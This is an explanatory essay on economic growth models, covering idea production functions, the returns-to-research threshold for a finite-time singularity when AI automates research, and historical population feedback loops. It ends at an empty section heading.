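# When automated research makes a growth model reach infinity in finite time

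## Growth models, ideas and the meaning of a finite-time singularity

Economic growth theory explains why output per person rises over the long run and what determines how fast it rises. In the United States, output per person has risen by about 2 per cent a year for 150 years. Since the work of Paul Romer, who shared the 2018 Nobel prize in economics, the leading explanation has been that people discover new ideas that make everyone's work more productive.

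The researchers in these models are normally people, but machines could take their place. In 1965 I. J. Good called the extreme case, in which machines design ever better machines, an "intelligence explosion". According to GovAI's *What If Automating AI R&D Triggers an Intelligence Explosion?* (2026), the AI company Anthropic reported in August 2026 that AI systems completed 26 per cent of its internal AI research and development with only high-level supervision, up from 1 per cent five months earlier. If progress adds researchers who then produce more progress, some growth models reach infinite output at a finite date. Other models use the same equation with different parameter values and give steady growth or growth that fades.

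### Why ideas are not like machines

Romer divided the world into ideas and objects. An object, such as a computer or an hour of a surgeon's time, serves one user at a time. An idea can serve any number of people at once, a property economists call nonrivalry. *Paul Romer* (Jones, 2019) gives one of Romer's favourite examples, oral rehydration therapy. This cheap mixture of water, salts and a little sugar saves children with diarrhoea from dying of dehydration, and the recipe does not run short as more parents use it.

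To double a factory's output, a firm can build an identical factory with the same number of workers and machines. Because ideas are nonrival, the second factory can use the same design, and the firm does not have to invent the product again. Doubling the objects alone therefore doubles output, so doubling them and improving the ideas as well must more than double it. Economists call this increasing returns to scale. For example, if output equals the level of technology times the number of workers, doubling both quadruples output.

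Income per person therefore depends on the total stock of ideas, not on ideas per head. A million office workers need a million computers, but somebody only has to write the spreadsheet code once.

Increasing returns alone do not cause an explosion, since they have been present all along while growth has stayed near 2 per cent. An explosion also depends on whether the economy can multiply whatever produces its ideas, and factories can make computers but not scientists.

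### The idea production function

Growth models describe research with one equation, the idea production function:

rate of change of A = c × E^λ × A^(1−β)

A is the level of technology, and E is research effort, which in the simplest case is the number of researchers. The constant c only sets the units. The exponent λ (lambda) determines how the rate of progress changes when more people do research at the same time. If λ is below one, doubling the researchers less than doubles the rate of progress because some of them duplicate each other's work, which economists call "stepping on toes". If λ is above one, researchers help each other more than they get in each other's way. The exponent β (beta) measures how fast ideas get harder to find, that is, how strongly past progress lowers the percentage gain from a given effort.

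Dividing both sides by A gives the version that is easier to think with:

growth rate of A = c × E^λ × A^(−β)

Suppose λ is one half, β is one, and 100 researchers improve technology by 2 per cent a year when A = 1. Raising their number to 400 doubles growth to 4 per cent, since the square root of four is two. Once A reaches 2, growth with the same 400 researchers falls back to 2 per cent. Keeping growth at 2 per cent after technology doubles therefore takes four times as many researchers.

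The ratio λ/β, written r, is called the returns to research. On a path of steady growth, r is the number of times technology doubles each time cumulative research effort doubles. Here r is one half, so effort has to double twice for technology to double once.

Many papers write φ (phi) for the exponent 1 − β, and Jones uses both forms. *The Past and Future of Economic Growth* (Jones 2021) points out that the sign of φ shows whether earlier discoveries help later research. When φ is positive (β below one), they do, and the same researchers add a larger absolute amount to A each year, though the percentage increase may still shrink. When φ is negative (β above one), even the absolute increase gets smaller.

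A measures different things in different models. In models of a whole economy, it is productivity, the output that a given quantity of labour and machines can produce. In models of AI research, it is usually software efficiency, the amount of research that a given amount of computing power can do. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) objects that this convention leaves out capability, meaning which tasks an AI system can do at all. Ord (2026) makes a similar objection in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*. He thinks "labour explosion" is a more exact name for what such models describe, and he regards them as something of a lower bound, since AI systems could also work on becoming more intelligent, not just cheaper to run.

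### Steady growth, with and without more researchers

Suppose technology grows at a constant percentage rate. Then the right-hand side of the growth-rate equation must be constant too, so E^λ has to rise exactly as fast as A^β. The first grows at λ times the growth rate of research effort and the second at β times the growth rate of technology. Setting the two equal gives

growth rate of A = (λ/β) × growth rate of E

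This is the balanced growth path, on which every variable grows at a constant rate. In the example above, research effort that grows by 4 per cent a year sustains technological growth of 2 per cent a year. If effort stops growing, technological growth slows towards zero but never reaches it. With a constant 100 researchers, A rises linearly, so its growth rate falls to 1 per cent after 50 years and 0.5 per cent after 150.

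Models with β above zero are called semi-endogenous growth models. "Endogenous" means that the model explains technology instead of taking it as given, and "semi" means that the long-run growth rate still depends on something outside the model, usually population. If a country puts a larger share of its people into research, the level of technology rises permanently but its growth rate rises only temporarily, and the share cannot keep rising past 100 per cent. *From Balanced Growth to Innovation Cycles* (2026) reaches the same result in a model with saving and capital, where saving and research intensity mainly determine long-run levels and population growth drives the long-run rate.

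Growth can stay above its long-run rate for decades. Jones attributes only about 0.3 percentage points of the 2 per cent annual growth in American incomes since the 1950s to population growth. Most of the rest came from more schooling, a rising share of people in research and a better allocation of talent, none of which can continue forever. He also calculates that if technology grows at 2 per cent against a long-run rate of 1 per cent, closing half the gap takes 14 years when β is 3 and 203 years when β is 0.2. A model without any kind of explosion can therefore produce decades of fast growth, so a surge after machines take over research would not prove that an explosion was happening.

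When β = 0, growth is fully endogenous, as in Romer's 1990 model. Ideas do not get harder to find in percentage terms, so a constant number of researchers sustains constant growth indefinitely. If the number of researchers keeps rising, the growth rate also rises without limit. But American research effort has grown many times over since the 1930s while productivity growth has stayed flat or declined, so most work on AI and growth assumes that β is above zero. Some economists keep β at zero and limit growth in another way. *Economic Growth under Transformative AI* (Trammell and Korinek, 2023) describes accounts in which additional researchers eventually contribute almost nothing, as if λ were zero as well. On those accounts, adding many artificial researchers would not have much effect either.

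### Growth that speeds up, and growth that reaches infinity

Aghion, Jones and Jones (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, distinguish two meanings of "singularity". In a "Type I" growth explosion, the growth rate rises without bound but is finite at every date. In a "Type II" explosion, output becomes infinite at a finite date. A single permanent increase in the growth rate, however large, is neither type.

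Their example of Type I is an economy in which machines do every task in production, so output equals A times the stock of machines. Without depreciation, output grows at the growth rate of A plus the saving rate times A. Because A grows exponentially, the growth rate of output eventually does too, but both are finite at every date.

Type II arises when the rate of change is a power of the level greater than one:

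rate of change of A = k × A^(1+ε), with ε above zero

The solution is a hyperbola. If g is the growth rate at the start, A passes every finite level before the date

t* = 1 / (ε × g)

With ε = 1 and initial growth of 2 per cent a year, A reaches infinity in year 50. The first doubling takes 25 years, the next 12½ and the next 6¼, so infinitely many doublings fit into 50 years. With ε = 0.1 and the same start, A takes 500 years to reach infinity. The three paths below all start at A = 1 with 2 per cent growth. In the middle row, the growth rate itself grows by 2 per cent a year.

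| Path | Year 25 | Year 40 | Year 49 | Year 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exponential | 1.6 | 2.2 | 2.7 | 7.4 |
| Type I | 1.9 | 3.4 | 5.3 | 595 |
| Type II (ε = 1) | 2 | 5 | 50 | none: infinite at year 50 |

For the first 25 years hardly any real data series would be clean enough to tell these paths apart.

Ord gives a general test for a finite-time singularity. If the rate of change of A is a positive function f(A), a small increase in A takes time equal to that increase divided by f(A). The time needed to reach infinity is therefore the integral of 1/f(A) from the starting level upwards, and there is a singularity if this integral is finite. It is finite for f(A) = A^(1+ε) but not for f(A) = A × log(A). In the second case the growth rate still rises for ever, but A follows a double exponential, which is finite at every date, so growth faster than exponential does not always produce a singularity.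 It does when f is a simple power of A, which is the usual assumption, so *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) can use "superexponential" and "explosive" as synonyms. From here on, "explosive" means heading for a finite-time singularity.

### What the infinity stands for

In 1960 von Foerster, Mora and Amiot fitted a hyperbola to two thousand years of world population data, and the curve reached infinity on Friday 13 November 2026. Li, Gao and colleagues (2026) describe this result in *The Singularity Has a Distribution*, written a month before that date, and note that the population remains finite.

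Ord doubts that anyone in the field believes in the infinity; researchers typically expect the model to stop matching reality before t*. According to Li and colleagues, Chan and colleagues, who set out the case for an AI-driven explosion in September 2026, also think that infinite progress in finite time marks the point where the model breaks down. Physicists treat singularities in much the same way, as a sign that some effect missing from the equations must take over.

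The models are still informative. Suppose technology in the Type II example follows the hyperbola until it reaches a ceiling at 1,000 times its starting level. It reaches that ceiling 18 days before year 50. With a ceiling of a million times the starting level, it arrives 26 minutes before. The height of the ceiling barely changes the date, but it determines the final level of technology, which the hyperbola can't predict. A good fit over a short period may still cover an enormous range of technology levels. The example doesn't show whether real research could follow the curve through those last weeks, when technology would have to double within days.

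### One notation

Papers on this subject use the same letters for different things, and in two cases confusing the meanings can reverse a conclusion. Aghion and colleagues use β for the share of tasks that machines do, so a high β favours growth in their paper but hinders it in most others. Ord uses r for the exponent on A once AI does all the research, which is 1 + λ − β. If λ is 1 and β is 3, Ord's r is −1, while the other version of r, λ/β, is one third. Both versions cross one when λ equals β.

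| Symbol here | Meaning | Elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| A | level of technology | Trammell and Korinek, on production: technology that makes machines more productive, with B for labour |
| E | research effort | R in Jones; S in Aghion and colleagues; L in Ord |
| β | how fast ideas get harder to find | 1 − φ in Aghion and colleagues |
| r = λ/β | returns to research | same in Li and colleagues; Ord's r is 1 + λ − β |
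| f | share of tasks done by machines | β in Aghion and colleagues; b in Trammell and Korinek |

### Questions to put to a growth model

Each of these takes for granted an answer to the ones above it.

1. If machines did all the research, would progress supply new research effort faster than ideas get harder to find?
2. Can the economy spend its extra output on more machines that do research, and does this second loop change the result?
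3. Does the result survive a small change in every parameter, or does it need one of them to have an exact value?
4. What values of λ and β fit the historical record?
5. What happens when software, hardware and the rest of the economy improve one another?
6. Which tasks stay with people, and how far can plenty elsewhere make up for them?
7. Can software research speed up if the computing power for experiments does not?
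8. What does the path look like when automation arrives gradually?
9. Do saving, investment and demand keep pace with what the technology allows?
10. How much research can go on in parallel, and how short can one cycle of it become?
11. Given the uncertainty in all these answers, how probable is explosive growth?

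## Testing whether fully automated research explodes

Good imagined an "ultraintelligent" machine that far surpasses the cleverest human at every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is an intellectual activity, this machine could design a better machine, and Good thought "there would then unquestionably be an 'intelligence explosion'". Ord notes that the argument relies on this step repeating, with each new machine designing a better one.

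Good's conclusion requires more than each machine being able to design a better one. It also needs a premise about how large the improvements are and how quickly they come. Suppose a machine with an intelligence of 1 designs one of 1.5, which designs one of 1.75, which designs one of 1.875, and so on, with each gain half the previous one. Every machine designs a better machine, but none reaches 2.

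Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, make this objection in economic terms. An explosion may not follow if ideas get harder to find, or if something machines cannot supply limits progress. The paper therefore separates two conditions that people often confuse. AI research is automatable once AI can make improvements at least as good as those of human researchers, at the same cost. Automatable research does not necessarily undergo "self-sustaining acceleration", in which progress speeds up with no growth in human labour, computing power or any other outside input.

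### A research workforce made of software

In the simplest case AI does all the research and nobody adds a computer. The number of effective researchers is then

E = C × A

where C is the fixed stock of computing power and A is software efficiency. If better software halves the computation needed for a day of research, the same computers can do the work of twice as many researchers.

The AI workforce could be very large from the start, though a large workforce can speed up progress without making it explosive. GovAI estimates that OpenAI's computers can generate about 10 trillion tokens (fragments of words) a day, and that an AI system uses about 500,000 tokens on a research task that takes a person a working day. That is equivalent to 20 million researchers, give or take a factor of ten, while the leading companies employ thousands of people. The estimate assumes that expert-level systems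 will cost about as much to run as today's.

To find out whether progress explodes, put C × A in place of E in the idea production function:

rate of change of A = c × (C × A)^λ × A^(1−β) = c × C^λ × A^(1+λ−β)

Dividing by A gives

growth rate of A = c × C^λ × A^(λ−β)

Each doubling of A now has two effects on the growth rate. It doubles the workforce, which multiplies the growth rate by 2^λ, and it uses up some of the easier ideas, which divides the growth rate by 2^β. There are three possible outcomes:

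- If λ is greater than β (r above 1), the growth rate rises with A and there is a finite-time singularity.
- If λ equals β (r = 1), the growth rate is constant and A grows exponentially.
- If λ is less than β (r below 1), the growth rate falls towards zero. A still rises without limit, but only as a power of time.

Cunningham and colleagues reach the same threshold through elasticities. An elasticity is the percentage change in one quantity when another rises by 1 per cent. Here a 1 per cent rise in A changes the rate of discovery by (1 − β) per cent directly and by λ per cent through the larger workforce, and growth accelerates if the sum is above one. Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, borrows the "reproduction number" from epidemiology and defines it as the strength of the feedback divided by the rate at which research gets harder. Improvements spread like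 an epidemic when this number, which equals r in the simple model, exceeds one.

The test does not depend on the stock of computers, C. Doubling C immediately multiplies the growth rate by 2^λ, which makes a singularity arrive sooner if one is going to happen and otherwise gives a boost that fades. For this reason, Burtsev argues that fast progress is neither necessary nor sufficient evidence of a self-amplifying loop. Li and colleagues let improvements arrive at random times and in random sizes, and proved that their version of the model still explodes if r is above one and never does otherwise.

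### Working out the date

Let g be the growth rate of A. Since g is proportional to A^(λ−β), it grows at λ − β times the growth rate of A:

rate of change of g = (λ − β) × g²

It follows that 1/g falls by λ − β in each unit of time, and growth becomes infinite when 1/g reaches zero. This gives the earlier formula for the blow-up date, with λ − β in place of ε:

t* = 1 / ((λ − β) × initial growth rate)

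The doubling time at any moment is 0.693/g, so it shrinks by 0.693 × (λ − β) months every month.

GovAI uses λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01, the averages of the central estimates that Ho and Whitfill (2025) give for three fields of AI research in *The Software Intelligence Explosion Debate Needs Experiments*. It starts from a doubling time of 4.5 months, which is roughly how often better software has recently halved the computing power needed to train a given AI system. The doubling time then shrinks by 0.27 months every month and reaches zero after 16.65 months. Each doubling takes about 0.76 times as long as the one before.

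With the same start but λ at 0.7 and β at 1, the doubling time lengthens by 0.21 months every month and reaches 17 months after five years. Technology's annual growth rate, measured in logarithms, falls from about 1.85 to about 0.49, which means from a pace that would multiply technology by 6.3 in a year to one that would multiply it by 1.6. The table gives the level of A on both paths, with an exponential for comparison.

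| Parameters | Month 6 | Month 12 | Month 16 | Month 60 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| λ = 1.40, β = 1.01 | 3.1 | 26 | 4,100 | none: infinite at month 16.65 |
| λ = β | 2.5 | 6.3 | 12 | 10,300 |
| λ = 0.7, β = 1 | 2.3 | 4.4 | 6.3 | 84 |

Even the fading path is fast by ordinary standards, since software becomes 84 times as efficient in five years.

"An initial doubling time of 4.5 months" can mean two things. In the calculation above, it describes the growth rate at the very start, and because growth then speeds up, the first doubling takes only 3.94 months. GovAI instead lets the first doubling last the full 4.5 months, and adds up nine doublings to find that progress becomes more than ten times faster in about 17 months. At that pace, a year of today's progress takes about five weeks. Li and colleagues calculate that on this reading the singularity comes at 19.00 months, less than two months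 after GovAI's tenfold acceleration. Whatever stops the real process would have to take effect during or before that interval.

### How much depends on λ

A λ of 1.40 is unusually high. It means doubling the number of researchers multiplies the rate of progress by 2.6, whereas the stepping-on-toes effect should keep the multiple at two or below. Ord assumes that λ is at most one, as do Whitfill and Wu (2025) in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*. Values above one are hard to believe over a wide range, since at 1.40, replacing 2,000 human researchers with 20 million equally good artificial ones would speed progress up 400,000 times. GovAI's calculation leaves out any such jump because it starts the loop at today's pace. GovAI also warns that economists have checked these equations against growth of a few per cent a year, and that the equations may fail for enormous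 quantities of research labour.

Does the explosion in the first example disappear, then, if λ has to stay at or below one? With λ = 1 and β still at 1.01, r is 0.99 and growth fades, though very slowly. But it isn't quite fair to change λ alone. On a balanced growth path technology grows at r times the growth rate of research effort, so a record of steady growth reveals the ratio of λ to β and says little about either one separately. Someone who lowers λ should therefore lower β as well. If r stays at 1.386 and λ falls to 1, the singularity comes after 23 months, and if λ falls to 0.5 it comes after 47. In general

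λ − β = λ × (1 − 1/r)

so r determines whether there is a singularity, and for a given r a smaller λ puts it off.

This is also why a rough comparison of growth rates can serve as a test. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* compares the pace of software improvement with the growth in research effort behind it and finds that software has probably grown faster, which in the simple model means r is above one.

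An r only slightly above one would matter much less than the word "singularity" suggests. A has to rise by a factor of 2^(1/(λ−β)) for the growth rate to double. That factor is about six when λ − β is 0.39 and about a thousand when it is 0.1. At 0.01, software would have to become 10^30 times as efficient before progress was twice as fast. GovAI accepts that computational and physical limits must eventually push r below one, and that nobody knows how far away those limits are. An economy with r = 1.01 would almost certainly reach those limits before anyone noticed the acceleration.

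### Faster than exponential, but never infinite

So far the rate of change of A, f(A), has been a power of A, which is convenient but leaves out some possibilities. Ord's test checks whether the integral of 1/f(A) is finite. For a power law, it gives the same answer as comparing λ with β, and the integral equals the t* found above.

*A Mathematical Framework for AI Singularity* (Jafari, Ozcinar and Anbarjafari, 2025) uses a comparison argument. If progress is always at least as fast as some power law with an exponent above one, a singularity must arrive no later than it would under that power law. If progress is never more than proportional to the current level, there is no singularity. Because the test relies only on these bounds, it does not require an exact formula for f, and small bumps in the curve make no difference.

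Ord's counterexample, f(A) = A × log(A), lies between these cases and gives double exponential growth with no singularity. This growth can still be fast. If it has the same initial growth rate as the examples above, and A starts at 2.72 so that its natural logarithm is 1, A grows by a factor of 47,000 in 16 months, against 4,100 on the path heading for infinity. The explosive path overtakes it only in the last week before the singularity.

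Ord suggests one way a function like this could arise. If A is the number of AI researchers, and each contributes in proportion to log(A) because they learn a little from one another, their combined output is proportional to A × log(A). Ord found that the futurist Ray Kurzweil had earlier preferred the same form, partly because it avoids an infinity. Other functions in the same family grow faster. Multiplying by log(log(A)) as well gives a triple exponential, which is still finite at every date, but raising that last factor to any power above one produces a singularity. The range between exponential and explosive growth is therefore narrow, and Ord concedes that any fishing-out of ideas or duplication of effort could easily push research out of it. The range becomes much wider once the model allows for the time each round of improvement takes.

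The counterexample limits what measurements can show, even if research never follows it. Suppose some measure of AI, A, grows by 10 per cent in the first month, 20 per cent in the second and 30 per cent in the third. Under the power-law assumption, rising growth rates would mean a singularity. But if the growth rate keeps rising by ten percentage points a month, A grows roughly as e^(0.05t²), with t in months, and stays finite forever. Whether growth reaches infinity in finite time depends on the whole curve out to infinity, so Ord concludes that measurements over a limited range can neither establish nor rule out a singularity unless one assumes the shape of the rest. Cunningham and colleagues expect "growth spurts", in which AI speeds up the parts of the work it is good at until the other parts limit progress. An r above one today is evidence that progress will accelerate for a while, but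 weaker evidence about where the acceleration ends.

### What it is that goes to infinity

The step from A to the number of researchers, E = C × A, is safest when A measures how efficiently AI systems run. If a system of fixed ability needs half as much computing power to run, there can be twice as many copies. But GovAI points out that the available estimates of r use training efficiency, meaning how much computing power it takes to produce a system of given ability. Better training makes researchers more capable rather than more numerous, so applying these estimates requires an assumption about how many ordinary researchers one better researcher is worth. GovAI treats the relation as proportional and calls that assumption potentially questionable.

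The result depends on how much the effective workforce grows when A doubles. If each doubling multiplies the workforce by 2^k, the condition for a singularity becomes k × r > 1. With r at 1.386, k must be above 0.72. k could easily be lower if better training mostly produces systems that make fewer mistakes on routine work. It could also be well above one, since no number of mediocre researchers may be able to replace a brilliant one.

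Efficiency is also different from intelligence. Ord doubts that even unlimited computing power would make current systems good at everything, because much recent progress has come from training on tasks where a program can check the answer, and many kinds of intellectual work have no such check. Cunningham and colleagues model this with two kinds of capability. "Narrow" capability improves algorithms and feeds back into research, while "broad" capability produces economic output. The narrow feedback loop can accelerate by itself, and broad capability may not follow if each gain in efficiency improves it less than the last.

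Whether growth counts as faster than exponential can depend on the scale used to measure it. Chess players' Elo ratings, for example, are logarithms of a more basic measure of strength, which gives the odds that one player beats another. Chess programs whose Elo ratings rise in a straight line are improving exponentially in those odds, and neither scale is obviously the right one. Similarly, a double exponential becomes an ordinary exponential when one takes its logarithm. But Ord concludes that switching between a measure and its logarithm cannot create or remove a singularity, because if A passes every finite level before t*, so does log(A).

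It can, however, change what the approach looks like. In the example with λ = 1.40, A has doubled about 5 times by month 12, 12 times by month 16 and 50 times by one minute before the singularity. If useful ability rises with the number of doublings, which is the logarithm of A, it would climb steeply to a fairly modest level and then grow to infinity entirely within the final minute, when no real research programme could keep up with the model.

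Some measures can reach infinity harmlessly. Engineers often record the average time between failures. A system that fails once in a hundred tasks has a success rate of 99 per cent, and one that fails once in a thousand has a rate of 99.9 per cent. When the time between failures becomes infinite, the success rate is simply 100 per cent. Ord compares this to the edge of a black hole, where the first equations contained an infinity that physicists later removed by changing coordinates.

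He applies the point to a widely used measure of AI progress, the time horizon published by the research organisation METR. It rates AI systems by how long a human expert would need to do the tasks they can complete. A system with an infinite time horizon would perform the kinds of computer task in the test with perfect reliability, however long they were. It might still learn slowly from new experience or lack originality, and another system might do the same tasks with far less computing power.

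## Reinvesting output in machines that do research

The software loop works with a fixed stock of computers. Over a longer period, an economy can also expand that stock. Better technology raises output, part of the extra output goes into building more computers, and those computers do more research. Davidson and colleagues call this the economic feedback loop, to distinguish it from the technological loop, in which research directly makes other research more productive.

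A similar feedback loop may have operated for most of human history, with people in place of machines. Better technology fed more people, and more people had more ideas.

### The older loop through population

Kremer (1993), in *Population Growth and Technological Change*, built a model of this older loop on two assumptions. One comes from Thomas Malthus. Land is limited, so extra people lower income per head, and population adjusts until income is back at the level where people just replace themselves. If land earns a third of output, technology that is 1 per cent better supports 3 per cent more people. The other assumption is that each person has the same chance of inventing something, however many other people there are. Because ideas are nonrival, twice as many people improve technology at twice the percentage rate. Together the two give

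growth rate of population = (inventiveness per person / land's share) × population

The growth rate is proportional to the level, which makes the path a hyperbola with ε = 1.

Kremer tested this on estimates of world population going back a million years. In the year 1, with 170 million people, population was growing by about 0.06 per cent a year. The rate was 0.6 per cent around 1800, with 900 million people, and 2 per cent in the 1960s, with 3 billion. The growth rate was about half a percentage point higher for each additional billion people, and the fitted line passed almost exactly through zero, as the model predicts. The oldest figures are archaeologists' guesses, but Kremer points out that random errors should hide the pattern. If someone underestimates the population at one date, growth after that date looks too fast, so small populations appear to grow quickly.

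Kremer gives two pieces of evidence against the idea that technology sped up by itself and population merely followed. He calculates that technological growth would then have had to depend so strongly on the existing level of technology that the doubling of technology since the Second World War would have made it eight times as fast, which did not happen. He also found that among societies with no contact with one another, those that started with more people had faster technological progress.

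The loop doesn't need Kremer's exact assumptions. With the general idea production function, the growth rate of population is proportional to population raised to the power

λ − (land's share × β)

and there is a singularity if this is positive. With λ at 1 and land's share at a third, β can be anything below 3. Ideas could get harder to find quite fast and population would still have exploded, because land, the one input that could not grow, was only a third of production.

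Von Foerster, Mora and Amiot had no such theory when they fitted their curve in 1960 and simply assumed that population growth rises with population. According to *Good news! The world won't end on Nov. 13, 2026* (Shendruk, 2026), they used 24 historical estimates, and their curve implied a population that doubled every five years by 2016 and every six months by the end of 2025. They chose the exact day, 13 November 2026, as a joke. *Scientists predicted doomsday for November 13, 2026* (Gibbs, 2026) quotes the mathematical biologist Joel Cohen, who says that 13 November was von Foerster's birthday and that the paper gave a margin of error of five and a half years either way. A little over 8 billion people were alive on that day.

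### Why the loop broke

Kremer's model explains both why the pattern lasted so long and why it failed. Population can only grow so fast, since children take years to raise. While technology improved slowly, population kept up, and income stayed near the level at which people just replace themselves. As progress accelerated, population fell behind and income per head began to rise. At low incomes, richer people have more surviving children, but beyond some level they have fewer, partly because time spent on children costs more when wages are high. From then on, better technology no longer produced more inventors at an increasing rate. *Population, Technology, and Growth* (Galor and Weil 1998) models the same change in three phases, from a Malthusian economy, in which population growth absorbs every improvement, to the demographic transition, when birth rates fall.

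World population growth peaked at about 2 per cent a year in the 1960s and had fallen to 1.8 per cent in the 1980s, when the 1960 curve implied more than 2 per cent and rising. Yet the curve's forecasts of total population stayed fairly accurate until about 1993, the historian Alan MacEachern told Gibbs. The feedback had been weakening for some twenty years before total population clearly diverged from the hyperbola. A good fit to the level of a quantity is therefore weak evidence that the mechanism behind it still works.

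Coefficient Giving's *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?* gives this history a lot of weight as evidence for an explosion driven by machines. Its reasoning is that the loop produced super-exponential growth before 1880, so we should expect it to do so again by default once AI can stand in for people. Others dispute the history. Participants in the discussion of *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?* debate whether a few separate jumps in the growth rate describe the record better than one smooth acceleration. One who defends the acceleration concedes that the growth rate may have risen less than proportionally with the level of output, and estimates an exponent of about 0.55 for world output since 10,000 BCE. That still implies a singularity, since any exponent above zero does. But even if the smooth curve is right, it measures the strength of a loop through births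 and farmland, and the strength of a loop through machines depends on different numbers.

### Buying researchers instead of raising them

Machines can restore the feedback loop between output and research because people can use output to buy more of them. Families had fewer children as they grew richer, but growing richer doesn't stop a firm from buying more computers. A firm can also put a new computer to work without waiting the twenty years it takes to raise a person. The models below assume that people save a constant share of output, though they might not.

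The first case Aghion and colleagues work through is their Type I explosion, in which machines do every production task while people go on doing the research. Suppose people save a fifth of output, a machine initially produces a quarter of its cost each year, and technology improves by 2 per cent a year. Without depreciation, output grows by 7 per cent a year at the start, 12 per cent after 35 years and 22 per cent after 70. Trammell and Korinek describe capital in such an economy as able to "self-replicate". There is no singularity because the machines don't speed up technological progress.

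In the second case people make the goods and machines do all the research. With K for the stock of machines,

growth rate of A = K × A^(−β)

growth rate of K = (saving rate × workers) × A / K

Multiplying the two equations cancels K and makes the product of the growth rates proportional to A^(1−β), which rises with A if β is below one. Aghion and colleagues show that technology eventually grows faster than the machine stock, so the square of A's growth rate exceeds this product. From then on, A's growth rate stays above some positive power of A, which is enough for a singularity.

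The threshold is β below one, as in the software loop with λ = 1, because doubling A doubles the output available to buy machines, just as it doubled the number of researchers in that loop. This threshold is demanding, since even complete automation of research produces no explosion in this example if β is one or more.

### When machines do only part of the work

The third case is the most useful, because it allows people to keep some tasks in both production and research. Output and technology follow

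Y = A × K^α × L^(1−α)

rate of change of A = c × K^γ × A^(1−β)

where L is a constant number of workers and c includes a constant number of human researchers. The exponent α is the automated share of production, and in a competitive economy it is also the share of income that goes to the owners of machines. The exponent γ is the automated share of research multiplied by λ. (Aghion and colleagues write β for the exponent called γ here. They also let technology affect output with an exponent of its own, which is one when A measures productivity.)

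This economy has a finite-time singularity if

γ > β × (1 − α)

Following a small improvement once round the loop shows where the condition comes from. Suppose technology gets 1 per cent better. Output rises by 1 per cent, which pays for more machines, and those machines produce more output, which pays for still more machines. Because workers do not multiply, the process settles down once the machine stock is 1/(1−α) per cent larger. With 1 per cent more machines, research eventually lifts technology by γ/β per cent. The whole trip turns a 1 per cent improvement into a further improvement of

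γ / (β × (1 − α)) per cent

If this is below one, each round is smaller than the last and the effects die out. If it is above one, each round is larger.

Kremer's condition has the same form, with land's share in place of labour's. In both cases, the input that does not grow with output weakens the feedback loop in proportion to its share of production.

The equations multiply powers of capital (K) and labor (L), which gives an elasticity of substitution of exactly one, so enough machines can always make up for a shortage of people. If the elasticity between tasks is below one, partial automation is not enough for this model to reach infinity in finite time.

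### The proof and its correction

The loop argument makes the condition plausible but doesn't prove it, because in a growing economy each round starts before the previous one has settled. Aghion and colleagues published a proof, but its last step was wrong. Philip Trammell found the error and supplied a correct proof of the same condition. Jones (2026), in *A.I., Automation, and Explosive Growth*, recalls that he had long suspected there was a cleaner argument and used the problem to test AI models. In December 2025 ChatGPT 5.2 Pro gave him one that he calls elegant, and he posted it in January 2026.

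The difficulty is that each stock appears in its own growth equation as well as in the other's. The new proof removes this difficulty by measuring both stocks on different scales. Without constants and depreciation, the proof is as follows.

1. Replace K by k = K^(1−α) and A by a = A^β. The rate of change of k is then proportional to a^n, with n = 1/β, and the rate of change of a is proportional to k^m, with m = γ/(1−α). Each variable now depends only on the other.
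2. Find how k and a move together. Dividing one equation by the other and integrating shows that k^(m+1) eventually rises in proportion to a^(n+1). (ChatGPT's version reaches the same relation by differentiating a second time.)
3. Use this relation to eliminate k. The rate of change of a is then proportional to a^η, where η = m(n+1)/(m+1).
4. Apply the usual test for a power law. There is a singularity if η is above one, which means that mn + m is greater than m + 1, or simply that mn is greater than one. Since mn = γ/(β(1−α)), this is the condition above.

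The change of scale works because K^(1−α) already accounts for the diminishing returns to machines, and A^β does the same for ideas. This leaves only the strength of the feedback, which Jones calls the "loop gain".

The four steps ignore depreciation, which removes a fixed percentage of the machines each year as they wear out. On an explosive path, the growth rate eventually exceeds any fixed percentage, so depreciation becomes negligible.

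Depreciation can delay a singularity for a long time, but it doesn't change the threshold. Suppose machines wear out so quickly that new ones do little more than replace the old. The stock k then stays roughly proportional to a^n, and substituting this into the equation for a makes the rate of change of a proportional to a^(mn). Growth still accelerates if mn is above one and fades if it is below.

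### Today's economy and a more automated one

A common estimate of β for the whole American economy is 3.1, with λ set to one. Take labour's share of production as 0.6 and the machines' share of research as 0.1. The condition requires γ to exceed

3.1 × 0.6 = 1.86

and γ is 0.1. An improvement of 1 per cent comes back from its trip round the loop as about 0.05 per cent. Reinvestment does raise growth today, but only by about a twentieth of what it would otherwise be.

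Automating research alone is not enough to close the gap. With λ at one, γ cannot exceed one even if machines do all the research, and that is well short of 1.86. Machines would also have to take over production, to the extent shown in the table.

| Machines' share of research | Machines' share of production needed for a singularity |
|---|---|
| 10% | above 97% |
| 30% | above 90% |
| 50% | above 84% |
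| 75% | above 76% |
| 100% | above 68% |

If the two shares rise together, the economy crosses the threshold at about 76 per cent. If machines do all of production, any positive share of research is enough to cross it, because even a small feedback into technology turns the Type I explosion into a Type II. Aghion and colleagues give an example in which machines do half of each activity and β is one half, which puts the economy well past the threshold for a singularity. This example differs from the table entirely because of β.

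The condition can also be written with r, the returns to research:

r × machines' share of research > labour's share of production

This form is safer because past growth is better evidence about r than about λ and β separately. Here r is 1/3.1, or 0.32. The left side is now 0.03 and could reach at most 0.32 with full automation, so people's share of production has to fall below 0.32.

Crossing the threshold does not bring the singularity close. Once growth has settled onto its hyperbola, the date follows from the earlier formula, t* = 1/(ε × growth rate of A), with

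ε = (γ − β(1−α)) / (γ + 1 − α)

Suppose machines do 80 per cent of production and 70 per cent of research. The condition holds, but ε is only 0.09, so if technology initially grows by 1 per cent a year, the singularity is about 1,100 years away. It is 170 years away if both shares are 90 per cent, and 100 years away if automation is complete. Automation would probably also raise the initial growth rate, because plentiful machines would take over work that is now held back by a shortage of people. If the initial rate is 10 per cent a year, the three figures fall to 113, 17 and 10 years. The loop through the whole economy can therefore be explosive and still take a long time to matter, unless automation is nearly complete or greatly raises the initial growth rate.

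### The mistake of holding the machines fixed

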